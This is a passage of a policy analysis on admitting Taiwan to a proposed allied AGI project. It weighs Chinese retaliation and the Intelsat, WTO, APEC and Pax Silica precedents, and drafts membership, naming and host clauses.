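China could have good reasons to want membership. If its leaders concluded that a US-led project would reach AGI first, they would be better off with a share of the profits and some say over the result than with neither. Xi's remarks about human control suggest he also sees a common danger. But the AI dialogue already lets Beijing discuss that danger without accepting anyone's rules, which makes membership less necessary.

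China faces much larger obstacles to joining than Taiwan. Under Forethought's plan, it would have to stop training frontier models on its own and accept an American majority and foreign kill switches. Its leaders are moving in the opposite direction. In the same November statement that criticised Taiwan's export controls, Xinhua reported that China's computing power for AI had grown 146% in a year and quoted a promise of further technological self-reliance. China would also be joining countries that restrict its access to chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed.

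An allied AI project with a public purpose like that of the Pax Silica group would displease China even if Taiwan had no part in it. Harici's *US forges ‘Pax Silica’ alliance to counter China* quotes the State Department's fact sheet, which describes the group as a partnership that does not aim to isolate others. But it also quotes Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the group, on moving together to "block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of foreign infrastructure investment.

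Beijing's conduct elsewhere partly supports Forethought's view. In 2023 China signed the declaration of the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration was not binding, and Taiwan did not attend. In 2024 China declined to endorse a blueprint on military AI at a summit in Seoul, which Taiwan did not attend either. Beijing also criticizes groups that leave Taiwan out. When the G7 countries were planning an alliance on critical minerals, a Chinese spokesman accused them of disrupting trade with the "self-made rules of a group", according to The Express Tribune.

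China has sometimes joined international organizations alongside Taiwan. The two joined APEC together in 1991, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) within weeks of each other, in December 2001 and January 2002. In both cases Beijing wanted the benefits of membership enough to accept Taiwan under a name it could tolerate. Beijing also let Taiwan observe the World Health Assembly from 2009 to 2016, when it was mostly willing to talk to the government in Taipei, but has blocked Taiwan's attendance for the ten years since. The older bargains are less secure than they look, since a dispute over a name kept Taiwan away from this year's WTO ministerial meeting.

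This history suggests that Beijing cares more about the order of entry and the name than about Taiwan's absence. That partly supports Forethought's plan, which offers membership to China and Taiwan together and resembles the WTO bargain. It also suggests that excluding Taiwan would add little to the chance that China joins. If, to use invented numbers, exclusion raised that chance from 1% to 3%, the founders would have to value Chinese membership at least 50 times as much as Taiwan's founding role to justify it. Exclusion therefore makes sense only if its effect is much larger than this or the gain from Chinese membership is enormous.

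The gain might be enormous, because a project that included China could end the race for AGI. Even a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of that could be worth more than extra certainty about packaging lines. Delaying Taiwan's membership also does limited harm if Taiwan can join later. But Forethought's approach gives Beijing a concession before Beijing has offered anything, and if China never applies, the reason for excluding Taiwan will remain.

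A deadline would fix much of this. The founders could hold places for both China and Taiwan for perhaps two years, then admit Taiwan on its own if Beijing had not begun serious talks. That would give China a reason to decide and tell Taiwan when its wait would end. But the deadline itself would become an issue in the next Trump–Xi meeting.

### Retaliation against other members

Allies may oppose a seat for Taiwan even if they privately favour it, because Beijing could punish them more easily than it could punish the United States. Beijing took no action against Washington that it linked to Taiwan after the January trade deal, but it had been putting pressure on Japan's exporters since November over brief remarks in parliament. It also punishes individuals. In early 2026 it announced countermeasures against Keiji Furuya, a Japanese member of parliament active on Taiwan, according to Taiwan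 Security Monitor.

China has already put economic pressure on countries that Forethought wants in the project for their chip industries. In 2017 it cut tourism to South Korea and forced many of the Korean retailer Lotte's stores in China to close after Seoul hosted an American missile-defence system. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, Beijing blocked exports from the company's plant in China, and German carmakers soon warned of shortages.

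Lithuania shows what a small member can expect. After it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in 2021 under a name Beijing rejected, its exports to China fell by about 80% over the first ten months of 2022, according to Chinese customs figures. Beijing also pressed companies from other countries to drop Lithuanian parts. Lithuania could absorb the direct loss because China bought only about 1% of its exports, but Australia, one of the proposed founders, sells China about a third of its goods exports. In January 2026, in a dispute unrelated to Taiwan, a Chinese ambassador threatened retaliation if Canberra forced a Chinese company to give up its lease on the port of Darwin.

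Rare earths would let Beijing act against several members at once. China processes most of the world's supply, and toolmakers in the Netherlands and Japan need magnets made from rare earths. After reports that TSMC had asked its suppliers to assess alternatives that do not use Chinese rare earths, a Chinese spokesman said the country's controls "regulate" exports and do not "prohibit" them (Global Times, *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*, 2026). But a licensing system still lets officials slow shipments to one company or country without announcing a ban.

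Allies reluctant to admit Taiwan would have to object early, because once Forethought's draft treaty was in force, the eight smaller founders could not keep Taiwan out without American votes. Beijing would probably press them hardest while the founders are still writing the text, when their influence is greatest. Some founding members reportedly limited Taiwan's role in Pax Silica, even though a seat for Taiwan there would have committed them to much less than the treaty would.

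Members could make the risk easier to accept by sharing its cost. Since 2023, European Union law has allowed joint measures against a country that uses trade to coerce a member, but only two of the nine proposed founders, Germany and the Netherlands, belong to the EU. The project could pay compensation from its own budget, or treat trade retaliation over Taiwan's membership as a breach for which the retaliating country loses its good standing. China might not care about losing that standing before the project had anything valuable to withhold, so compensation would matter more in the early years. A fund that covered 0.8% of a member's exports, roughly Lithuania's direct loss, would be cheap for a project spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Covering Australia's exports to China would be much more expensive.

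## Choosing a name and legal form for Taiwan's participation

All nine countries on Forethought's list of founders belong to the WTO alongside Taiwan, although none of them recognises it as a state. This is possible because the WTO admits customs territories as well as states. Governments have agreed on other wordings for Taiwan's participation in other organisations, and the founders of an AI project could borrow from any of them.

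### The formulas in use

APEC's members are "economies", so membership implies nothing about statehood. China, Taiwan and Hong Kong joined together in 1991, after South Korea, that year's host, negotiated a memorandum of understanding with each. According to the Taiwanese foreign ministry statement in Focus Taiwan's *Gov't says Taiwan a full APEC member, blasts TAO's 'one-China' remark* (2026), Taiwan is called Chinese Taipei under its memorandum and has an equal footing with other members, and the text does not mention a one-China principle. The ministry also says that in China's memorandum APEC only took note of Beijing's one-China principle and did not accept it, 聯合新聞網 reports. Each government can therefore cite its own text. This is Taipei's account, but Beijing, which also refers to the memoranda, quotes nothing from them that contradicts it.

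Taiwan accepted a lower rank of representative in return. Its president does not attend the APEC leaders' summit, and its foreign minister does not attend the ministerial meetings. The lower rank does Taiwan little harm because APEC's decisions are not binding, but it would do more harm in a project whose members voted on whether to deploy an AI model.

The 1994 agreement that created the WTO admits any state or "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its foreign trade. Taiwan joined in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu (Chinese Taipei)", according to Africanews' *Taiwan skips WTO meeting after Cameroon labels it ‘Province of China’* (2026). The name lists the islands where Taipei collects tariffs. Taiwan has the same rights as other members, including the right to bring cases, and in 2016 it won a ruling against Canada over duties on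 steel pipe. In return, it gave up the name Republic of China and its place in the queue. It had applied to the WTO's predecessor in January 1990, but in 1992 the members agreed to settle China's application first.

Fisheries bodies had a practical reason to include Taiwan, because catch limits do little if one of the world's largest high-seas fleets ignores them. A 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks extends its rules to "fishing entities", a category that fits Taiwan. The 2000 treaty on tuna in the western and central Pacific lets a fishing entity that accepts the rules take part in decisions.

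The southern bluefin tuna commission needed a different solution, because only states can join the 1993 convention that Australia, Japan and New Zealand signed. In 2001, without amending the convention, the commission passed a resolution creating an "Extended Commission", which Taiwan joined the next year as the "Fishing Entity of Taiwan". Taiwan votes there like any other member, and the Extended Commission's decisions become those of the original commission by default. But Taiwan is not a party to the convention, and the states that are could in theory overrule the Extended Commission. Taiwan was probably able to use its own name because China is not a member. Taiwanese officials attend the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, which belongs to the UN system, only as invited experts.

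The founders of an AI project could use the same device. They would sign a treaty among states, then create a wider council by resolution, admit Taiwan to it and do nearly all their business there. No parliament would have to ratify a treaty that named Taiwan. But the states that created the council could abolish it, so Taiwan would want the treaty to protect the council.

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum is the closest precedent for an allied AI project. The United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan founded it by joint declaration in April 2022. APEC, where China and Russia have a say, had a scheme for certifying how companies handle personal data across borders. The founders moved that scheme out of APEC and opened it to other countries. Taiwan takes part in the forum's decisions, which are made by consensus, and its only concession was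 using the name Chinese Taipei. Beijing did not respond with a military exercise or a trade ban that it linked to the forum. This suggests that the previous section's 25% estimate for a seat under an agreed name may be too high, though certifying privacy practices matters far less to Beijing than building AGI would.

Taiwan also follows the rules of some groups that it cannot join. It belongs to none of the four main export-control regimes, which cover conventional arms and dual-use goods, nuclear technology, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, but it voluntarily writes their control lists into its own law. This requires no signature or agreed name, but Taiwan gets no vote and no regular access to the information members share about suspicious buyers. The International Atomic Energy Agency ended Taiwan's membership in 1971 but has continued to inspect its nuclear sites under an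 agreement with Taipei and Washington. An AI treaty could similarly put inspectors in TSMC's factories without making Taiwan a party, though Taipei would have no say over the duties it accepted.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that people wrongly treat participation as recognition. In a conversation published on archive.tw, Tang proposes dividing participation into layers, such as data sharing, standard-setting and joint exercises, so that Taiwan can join wherever it has something to contribute. In an AI project, this could bring Taiwanese engineers into security and chip-planning work long before governments agreed to give Taiwan a vote. The risk is that Taiwan's role would stay limited to technical work, because the other members would already have what they needed from it.

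### How Taiwan lost its place in Intelsat

Taiwan once belonged to Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its plan. Its government ratified Intelsat's permanent agreement as the Republic of China on 25 February 1972, four months after UN Resolution 2758. Intelsat was not a UN body, so the resolution did not bind it. Taiwan was one of the original parties when the agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

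The agreement even had a safeguard that seemed to cover Taiwan. New members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where Beijing had taken over China's seat in 1972. But under Article XVI, no party would have to leave Intelsat as a direct result of a change in its status in that agency.

The safeguard did not save Taiwan's membership. The German journal China aktuell (October 1976) reported that Intelsat's second assembly had admitted the People's Republic in Taiwan's place. The treaty record shows that Taiwan gave notice of withdrawal on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, so it was not formally expelled. Taiwan probably resigned because it expected to lose the vote. Under Intelsat's rules, a party that gave notice lost its votes immediately but still owed its share of spending already authorised.

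China aktuell also wrote that 95 states approved China's admission, but 95 was probably the total membership rather than the number of votes in favour, because the treaty record lists 95 parties in the autumn of 1976, including Taiwan.

China acceded to the Intelsat agreement on 16 August 1977 and declared that the signatures of "the Chiang clique usurping the name of China" were void, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*). The agreement allowed no reservations, but Beijing attached the declaration anyway. It had little practical effect because Taiwan had already left Intelsat. A similar declaration could matter much more in an AI project, because Beijing could argue that if Taiwan's signature was never valid, neither were Taiwan's shares or the promises made to it.

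The safeguard failed mainly because only states could be members. Both governments claimed to be the state called China, so the assembly could treat the dispute as one over who should fill China's seat. Article XVI protected Taiwan from losing its place because of its status in the telecommunication agency, but not from another government claiming the same membership.

The decline in American voting power made this easier. Under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, the United States always had at least 50.5% of the votes, according to Forethought's history of the organisation. The permanent agreement capped the American share at 40% and gave each country one vote in the assembly, so by 1976 the United States could no longer block an assembly decision alone. It might not have tried, since it was already moving towards recognising Beijing.

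Taiwan lost its vote and its return on investment in Intelsat, but not necessarily its satellite service, because Intelsat had to serve all areas of the world without discrimination and charge every user the same rate for the same service. Losing a seat in an AI project could hurt Taiwan far more if the project kept its best models for members.

If the founders might later admit China, they should first write Taiwan's status into the charter and make accepting it a condition of entry. They should also avoid starting with quick interim terms. Intelsat's founders started with such terms and promised to renegotiate the whole arrangement within a few years. A similar promise here would reopen the question of Taiwan's seat, possibly just as China was considering whether to join.

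### What happened when China joined

Joining before China has not reliably protected Taiwan. The kind of seat it holds seems to matter more than the order of entry.

| Body | What kind of member Taiwan was | Order of entry | Result for Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | a state | Taiwan first; China in 1977 | lost its membership |
| Asian Development Bank | a country | Taiwan in 1966; China in 1986 | kept its membership but lost control of its name |
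| APEC | an economy | together in 1991 | kept its membership, with limits on rank |
| WTO | a customs territory | China in December 2001; Taiwan in January 2002 | kept its membership |
| Extended Commission for southern bluefin tuna | a fishing entity | Taiwan in 2002; China not a member | not yet tested |
| Global privacy forum | a founding member | Taiwan in 2022; China not a member | not yet tested |

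The Asian Development Bank's history shows what could happen if an AI project admitted Taiwan as a founder and China later. Taiwan helped found the bank as the Republic of China. When China joined in 1986, Taiwan kept its membership, partly because the United States insisted, but the bank renamed it "Taipei,China" without Taiwan's consent. Taiwanese delegates boycotted the annual meetings for two years and then returned under protest. Taiwan also had money invested in Intelsat but lost its membership there, so a financial stake alone does not explain why it stayed in the bank. American support probably mattered more.

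The pattern in the table is less reliable than it looks, because political circumstances also differed. China joined Intelsat when governments were rushing to recognise it, whereas it wanted WTO membership enough to accept Taiwan's membership too. An AI project that needed China more than China needed it would have less leverage to include Taiwan.

### Two tests in 2026

The WTO gives Taiwan one of its strongest legal positions in any international body, but in March 2026 Taiwan missed the organisation's main meeting for the first time since joining. Cameroon, which hosted the meeting in Yaoundé from 26 to 29 March, listed the Taiwanese delegates' nationality in its travel papers as "Taiwan, Province of China". Taiwan asked the WTO's secretariat and director-general for help, with support from the United States, Japan and others (Chao 2026, *Taiwan withdraws from WTO event in Cameroon over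 national designation*). Cameroon refused to change the label, calling it a matter of its "foreign policy", and on 20 March Taiwan's foreign ministry announced that the delegation was withdrawing.

Cameroon offered visa waivers to replace the original papers. The waivers left out the delegates' nationality, misspelled some of their names and listed nearly all of them as women, the ministry said in a statement reported by Agence France-Presse. Only one delegate's details were completely correct, according to *台灣首度被迫缺席WTO會議 林佳龍：未來要在「抗議中參與」* (周, 2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Taiwan's representative to the WTO concluded that there was no time to correct the papers and fly the delegation out. The WTO declined to comment on the dispute.

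In August Ma Wen-chun, an opposition legislator, argued that Taiwan should at least have sent the one delegate whose papers were in order. Ma also warned that other hosts could now use visas and names to keep Taiwan out. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung largely agreed and told legislators that in future Taiwan should take part while protesting, 周 reports. Taiwan has taken part under protest in the Asian Development Bank for decades.

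But travelling on doubtful papers can be dangerous. In June, Kenyan immigration officers detained two members of Taiwan's delegation to an ocean conference in Mombasa, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan withdraws from ocean conference after Kenya detains delegates* (2026). Taiwan's government blamed Chinese pressure and withdrew from the conference. It also said that Kenya had revoked Taiwanese scientists' visas at the last minute, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says its delegates have been barred from ocean conference in Kenya* (2026). Correct papers therefore do not protect delegates if the host government later decides not to admit them.

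The second test looked harder because China was the host. China had promised in writing in 2024 that Taiwan could participate equally, while it was seeking to host this year's APEC meetings, according to Lin in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China's harder stance toward Taiwan may impact 'equal participation'* (2025). By November 2025, Lin was complaining that Beijing had added many conditions. Taiwan boycotted the summit when China hosted it in 2001, after a disagreement over whom Taiwan could send.

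This year's APEC ministerial meetings went better than Taipei had feared, with one important exception. The trade ministers' meeting in Suzhou in May passed with "little visible friction", observers told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA for *Signs emerge on how APEC host China could handle Taiwan’s participation*. In September Labour Minister Hung Sun-han went to Nanjing on the first visit by a minister from President Lai's government, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event* (2026). But the same month, China blocked Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin from a meeting in Guangzhou for political reasons, a Taiwanese official says in Fakti's *Taiwan reports cases of improper treatment by China during APEC meetings*.

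The next dispute was over the summit invitation. In 2014 a Chinese official had delivered it by hand, but this time Beijing emailed it. On 4 November the Taiwan Affairs Office replied that Taiwan could attend if it followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice (Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026)). On 11 November Lai's office named Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, as its envoy and asked China for a written guarantee of "equality, dignity and security" for the delegation, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy* (2026).

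Shih attended the summit in Shenzhen, although no public evidence has emerged that Beijing gave the guarantee. Taiwan's delegation said he spoke with the leaders of 13 countries on the first day, according to Soha's *Nhân vật sừng sỏ xuất hiện tại APEC* (2026). The two governments never agreed on the terms of Taiwan's participation. Lai said Taiwan was attending on an equal basis, while China's foreign ministry cited the one-China principle (The Straits Times' *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an ‘equal basis’* (2026)).

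Taiwan thus attended a summit in China under a memorandum, but missed a meeting in Cameroon at which a treaty gave it full rights. One reason is that Taipei and Beijing had more time to negotiate. They held 17 rounds of talks between China's selection as host in late 2024 and the end of the summit, while the dispute with Cameroon reached a crisis less than a week before the meeting. China also wanted a successful year as host, and had needed the other members' support to be chosen. Cameroon apparently had little to lose. An AI project should therefore get a host's promises before awarding it a meeting, because the other members lose most of their leverage afterwards.

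Taiwan's official insisted that Beijing's treatment of the delegation this year would not set a precedent. Beijing may disagree, since its spokespeople describe "established practice" as a condition of attendance and can now cite 2026 as part of that practice.

### Who may join, and who speaks for Taiwan

The membership rule matters most, because it determines what Beijing can later claim. If only states can join, admitting Taiwan means treating it as one. If economies can join, Taiwan can enter on the terms Beijing has tolerated in APEC since 1991. The rule could also admit a Taiwanese organisation, such as a state investment fund or research institute, which would provoke Beijing least.

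Intelsat let each state designate a telecommunications company to sign a separate operating agreement, hold shares and vote on the board. But when a state left, its company had to leave too. An AI project could remove that link, so that a Taiwanese fund could hold shares and vote even if Taiwan's government never signed anything. The fund, like TSMC, could not make the promises that only a government can, though.

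The representative's rank matters for a similar reason. Taiwan usually sends former officials or business executives to APEC summits, and Shih could speak for Lai there. A vote on deploying an AI model would need someone who could commit the government, often at short notice. Written ballots would solve most of this. The government could vote from Taipei, and its envoy could attend the meeting without needing the power to commit it.

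### Drafting and testing the clauses

A first draft of the three clauses, in plain English, could read as follows:

- Membership. Any state may join, and so may any economy that sets its own trade and export rules. The authorities that set those rules represent the member. Joining does not mean that one member recognises another as a state.
- Name. Each member takes part under the name written in the annex, in every official language. Only that member can agree to change it.
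- No expulsion. No member loses its seat, votes or shares because another member joins, because its diplomatic relations change, or because of its status in another organisation. Changing this clause requires every member's consent.

The membership clause follows the WTO's test of autonomy over trade, which Beijing accepted in practice when China and Taiwan joined weeks apart. It adds export rules to that test because an AI project would depend on them. The name clause covers every official language because translation can change the meaning. Taiwan competes at the Olympics as "Chinese Taipei", but Beijing typically says "China Taipei", which implies that Taiwan belongs to China. The Chinese-language version of the name would become urgent once China joined.

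The table applies this draft to the events at Intelsat and in Yaoundé.

| Event | Effect under the first draft | What the founders should add |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan loses its place in UN agencies | none | nothing |
| Beijing claims Taiwan's seat as the government of China | the claim fails, because Beijing does not set Taiwan's export rules; it can apply for its own seat | nothing |
| Members vote to admit China in Taiwan's place | Taiwan can veto the change | nothing |
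| Taiwan gives notice under pressure | Taiwan leaves, as in 1976 | a year's notice, during which Taiwan keeps its votes and can change its mind |
| Beijing declares Taiwan's signature void | no rule covers this | new members must accept the existing members and their names in writing |
| The host writes "Province of China" on travel papers | the host can argue that visas are its own business | a host agreement that covers travel papers |
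| Corrected papers arrive too late | the meeting goes ahead without Taiwan | a deadline for papers and a right to vote remotely |

The first draft would have blocked the direct route that Beijing took at Intelsat, but not the two indirect ones. The charter should instruct whichever government keeps the treaty records to reject any accession that disputes another member's signature. A ban on reservations would not be enough, because Intelsat had one. China could still state its position in a separate memorandum, as it did in APEC, and the project could take note of it. That would let Beijing protect its claim at home without affecting Taiwan's rights.

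To prevent a repeat of the problems at Yaoundé, the founders would need a host clause alongside the other three. Before the project awarded a meeting, the host would sign an agreement to admit every delegate a member chose, whatever their rank, to use the names in the annex or leave nationality blank, and to issue the papers 60 days before the meeting. For a conference opening on 26 March, the deadline would have been 25 January, giving Taiwan two months to get errors corrected. If the host missed the deadline or revoked a visa, the member could take part by video and vote remotely, and the project could move the meeting.

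Remote voting is the most useful of these rules because it works even when the host breaks its promises. It also removes most of the reason to obstruct Taiwan's delegates, since Taiwan could still vote if they were kept out of the room. Letting an excluded member block the whole meeting would be a mistake, because any government could then stop a vote by starting a dispute over delegates' papers.

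The clauses should also cover an invasion. Under the draft, whichever authorities set Taiwan's export rules represent it, so if China conquered the island, the membership clause would give Beijing Taiwan's seat, votes and shares. The founders should add that authorities who take control by force do not inherit a membership. The seat would remain empty, and the other members would hold the shares in trust until they agreed unanimously on who should have them. Taiwan could not draft this rule alone, because the rule would have to bind the other members after Taiwan's government had lost the power to object.

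## Running a bilateral track beside a multilateral group

Founders who cannot agree on a name or a membership rule can still work with Taiwan through a parallel bilateral track. Washington has set one up at least twice, most recently for Pax Silica, whose subject is close to that of an allied AI project.

### From guest to non-signatory participant

Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025) reports that the State Department's press release of 11 December 2025, the day before the first Pax Silica summit, did not list Taiwan among the participants or guests. A department spokesperson then described Taiwan as a "special guest", according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Invited As Special Guest to US Pax Silica Summit*. The group's fact sheet listed Taiwan under "guest contributions", along with Canada, the EU and the OECD.

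Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs the group, told reporters on 16 December that Taiwan had taken part in the discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors. He said Washington had chosen not to duplicate its talks with Taipei under the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD), a yearly round on supply chains and technology that began in November 2020.

Duplication is a weak explanation, because Japan also had bilateral arrangements with Washington and still signed the declaration. The two governments even issued a separate *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). When a reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, Helberg asked for "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis". That sounds more like a political difficulty than an overlap of agendas.

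The consultancy BowerGroupAsia gave its clients a different account. Heidlage and Kolluru, in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, cite unnamed sources who said that two founding members had asked for Taiwan's role to be limited. No government or named official appears to have confirmed this. They also write that Israel attended without signing, although official lists name it as a signatory. The claim about Taiwan is plausible, since Beijing can punish most allies more easily than it can punish the United States, but it rests on this one anonymously sourced note.

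How Taiwan could gain entry depends on which account is right. If two allies objected, Taipei would have to win them over, or Washington would have to overrule them. If Washington itself hesitated because of its trade talks with Beijing, the allies could press for Taiwan's entry and still fail.

AIT and TECRO signed their joint statement on 27 January 2026, during the sixth EPPD round. Focus Taiwan reported that Helberg called it a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry. The State Department now lists Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant". In *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, another BowerGroupAsia note, Hammond-Chambers considers this status deliberate because it puts Taiwan inside the trusted group without the political and legal steps of joining.

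The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the first summit in December without signing, and the EU came as a guest, as Taiwan did. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published in The National after the June summit, lists all three as members. Taiwan sent a deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, to the June summit, but it had still not signed by 26 November, according to *Taiwanese firms waiting to see US commitment before betting on Pax Silica* (2026), an article on the Philippine news site Philstar.

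Some early reports gave six or eight signatories at the launch, but the Australian and Singaporean governments both list seven: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from a Washington technology think tank, counts 25 by August. Mondaq later counted 24 countries, and the difference is probably the EU, which is not a country.

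The EU's signature also removes one possible objection to Taiwan signing, that only states can sign. The Commission signed on the EU's behalf in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

### What Taiwan endorsed and what it missed

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, is about a page long. Its signatories mostly "encourage", "believe" and "seek". They come closest to a promise when they say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and "intend" to strengthen economic and national security cooperation. The declaration sets up no budget, secretariat, voting rule or procedure for admitting new signatories. *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital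 Development and Information, calls the declaration non-binding, and *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, finds no new semiconductor policy in it.

In the joint statement, Taiwan endorses those principles and says it intends to cooperate with the United States and the declaration's other signatories. Only the United States signed the statement with Taiwan, but the statement covers subjects that the declaration leaves out, such as the certification of drone parts.

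| Subject | Pax Silica declaration | AIT–TECRO joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | governments, and the Commission for the EU | two unofficial offices |
| Supply-chain principles | signatories set them out | Taiwan endorses them |
| Cooperation with the other signatories | mutual | Taiwan offers it; only the United States has signed in return |
| Drone parts, tax barriers to investment | not covered | covered |

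Taiwan missed little in legal terms by not signing, because the signatories made few promises to one another. The practical benefits of signing are also modest so far. Signatories are to get "concierge" help in buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The Atlantic Council also notes that foreign companies appear ineligible to join the American consortia that sell complete AI systems abroad, so signing would probably not let a Taiwanese server maker join them.

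Taiwan may get some benefits without signing. The State Department has set aside $50 million for PaxPass, the customs-clearance platform it announced in June. The department's *Questions and Answers* for grant applicants describes what seems to be the same project, which starts with a pilot in Panama. The second phase is open to signatories and to "countries/economies targeted by the Department as potential partners". The word "economies" could cover Taiwan, but applicants would have to propose including it and the department would have to agree.

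Taiwanese companies can also take part in the group's first planned industrial site without their government's signature. The Philippines, which signed in April, has offered 1,620 hectares at New Clark City, north of Manila. Its finance secretary said in July that Foxconn was poised to become the main tenant. James Huang, who chairs Taiwan's trade-promotion council, spoke almost as if Taiwan were a member when he said Taiwan and the Philippines could be partners "supporting each other in Pax Silica" (*Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says*, 2026).

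Taiwan has no control over the agreement that would finalise the hub at the same site. President Trump visited Manila in November without signing it. *Taiwanese firms waiting to see US commitment before betting on Pax Silica* reports that Best Chang, who heads a Taiwanese business chamber in the Philippines, said most of the companies he had spoken with were waiting for the agreement before investing. Taiwan was the largest source of approved foreign investment in the Philippines in the third quarter, with nearly half the total, but the hub's terms are a matter for Washington and Manila. Signing the declaration would not have given Taipei a part in their talks, because signatories get no say in one another's projects.

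Signatories have more chance to influence the wording. The Lithuanian government's September 2026 copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* has "enhancing investment security" where the original has "cooperating on investment security". The change is tiny and may only be a local variation. But if the signatories revised the text, Taiwan has endorsed a version that is no longer current and had no vote on the new one. A revision could also help Taiwan if the drafters replaced "our nations", the main phrase that fits Taiwan awkwardly, with "our economies", which they use elsewhere in the text.

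The difference between endorsing and signing would be much greater in a project like Forethought's, where members would own shares, vote on deployment and have a right to buy chips. If Taiwan only endorsed the project's principles, it would get none of these.

### Three earlier attempts

In May 2022 the Biden administration launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework with 12 other countries. Taiwan wanted to join, and 52 US senators had urged the administration to include it, but it was left out, reportedly because some Southeast Asian governments feared Beijing's reaction. Nine days after the launch, Washington and Taipei announced their own talks, the US–Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade.

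The parallel talks went faster than the framework at first. AIT and TECRO signed an agreement on customs procedures, regulation, small businesses and corruption in June 2023, and the framework's members signed their first agreement, on supply chains, that November. But the framework's agreement came into force in February 2024, ten months before Taiwan's. Neither agreement lowered tariffs. *President Lai holds press conference on Taiwan-US Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2026) quotes Lai calling the Taiwan initiative the most comprehensive trade agreement between the two sides since 1979. In February 2026 he was still speaking of advancing the next round.

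The framework members' supply-chain agreement set up a crisis network through which a government facing a shortage can ask all the others for help. Taiwan has no claim on that network, and its agreement with the United States does not commit Japan, South Korea or Australia to anything.

Taiwan took part in the Chip 4 talks. In 2022 Washington proposed a semiconductor group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together make most of the world's advanced chips and much of the equipment and materials for them. AIT convened an online preliminary meeting that September, and senior officials met online the following February. South Korea was reluctant throughout because Samsung and SK Hynix had large factories in China and sold many of their chips there. It was careful to describe the talks as a working group, not an alliance.

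Taiwan's participation in Chip 4 raised few formal problems because the officials met by video and had no joint text to sign. The group has shown little public activity since then, and the Elcano Royal Institute mentions it only as one of several arrangements that preceded Pax Silica. Chip 4 suggests that Taiwan can join allied governments in a small group on chips, but it is poor evidence that such a group can take on duties.

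Taiwan signed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a statement of democratic principles that Washington published on 28 April 2022. Audrey Tang, then a minister without portfolio, signed for Taiwan at a virtual ceremony hosted by the White House, the Taipei Times reported. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Commission also signed. Taiwan appeared on the official list as "Taiwan". Beijing's next large exercise around the island came three months later, after Nancy Pelosi's visit.

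| Arrangement | Taiwan's part | Was there a text to sign? | What the others shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-Pacific Economic Framework | none; separate trade initiative | yes, binding agreements | a crisis network and other committees |
| Chip 4 | full participant | no | talks |
| 2022 internet declaration | signatory | yes, non-binding | principles |
| Pax Silica | guest, then non-signatory participant | yes, non-binding | principles, summits and some funded projects |

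Several features of the internet declaration made Taiwan's signature easy. The White House's *United States and 60 Global Partners Launch Declaration* (2022) uses the word "partners", which does not imply statehood. With about 60 signers, no government stood out for appearing beside Taiwan. They signed online, so nobody had to arrange flags, seating or a group photograph. The declaration created no organisation, so signing committed nobody to meet Taiwan again as a fellow member.

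Pax Silica is also non-binding and has a signatory that is not a state, so legal form cannot explain the difference. It began with only seven signatories, whose officials signed together in Washington, and has continued as a group with summits and projects, so a government uneasy about Taiwan had more reason to object in December 2025 than in April 2022.

That unease should have faded as the group grew to 25, since each signatory now attracts less attention, but Taiwan's status has not changed. This is modest evidence that Washington's own caution matters at least as much as the alleged objections of two founders. The June summit fell between Trump's meetings with Xi in May and September, when the administration had reason to avoid a new dispute over Taiwan. Other explanations are possible, including that Taipei is content to wait for better terms.

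### Terms for a track beside an AI project

The founders of an AI project could design a parallel track that avoids most of the weaknesses of the Pax Silica arrangement. They would need to do so before the project opened, because members would have little reason to improve the track once Taiwan's chips were arriving.

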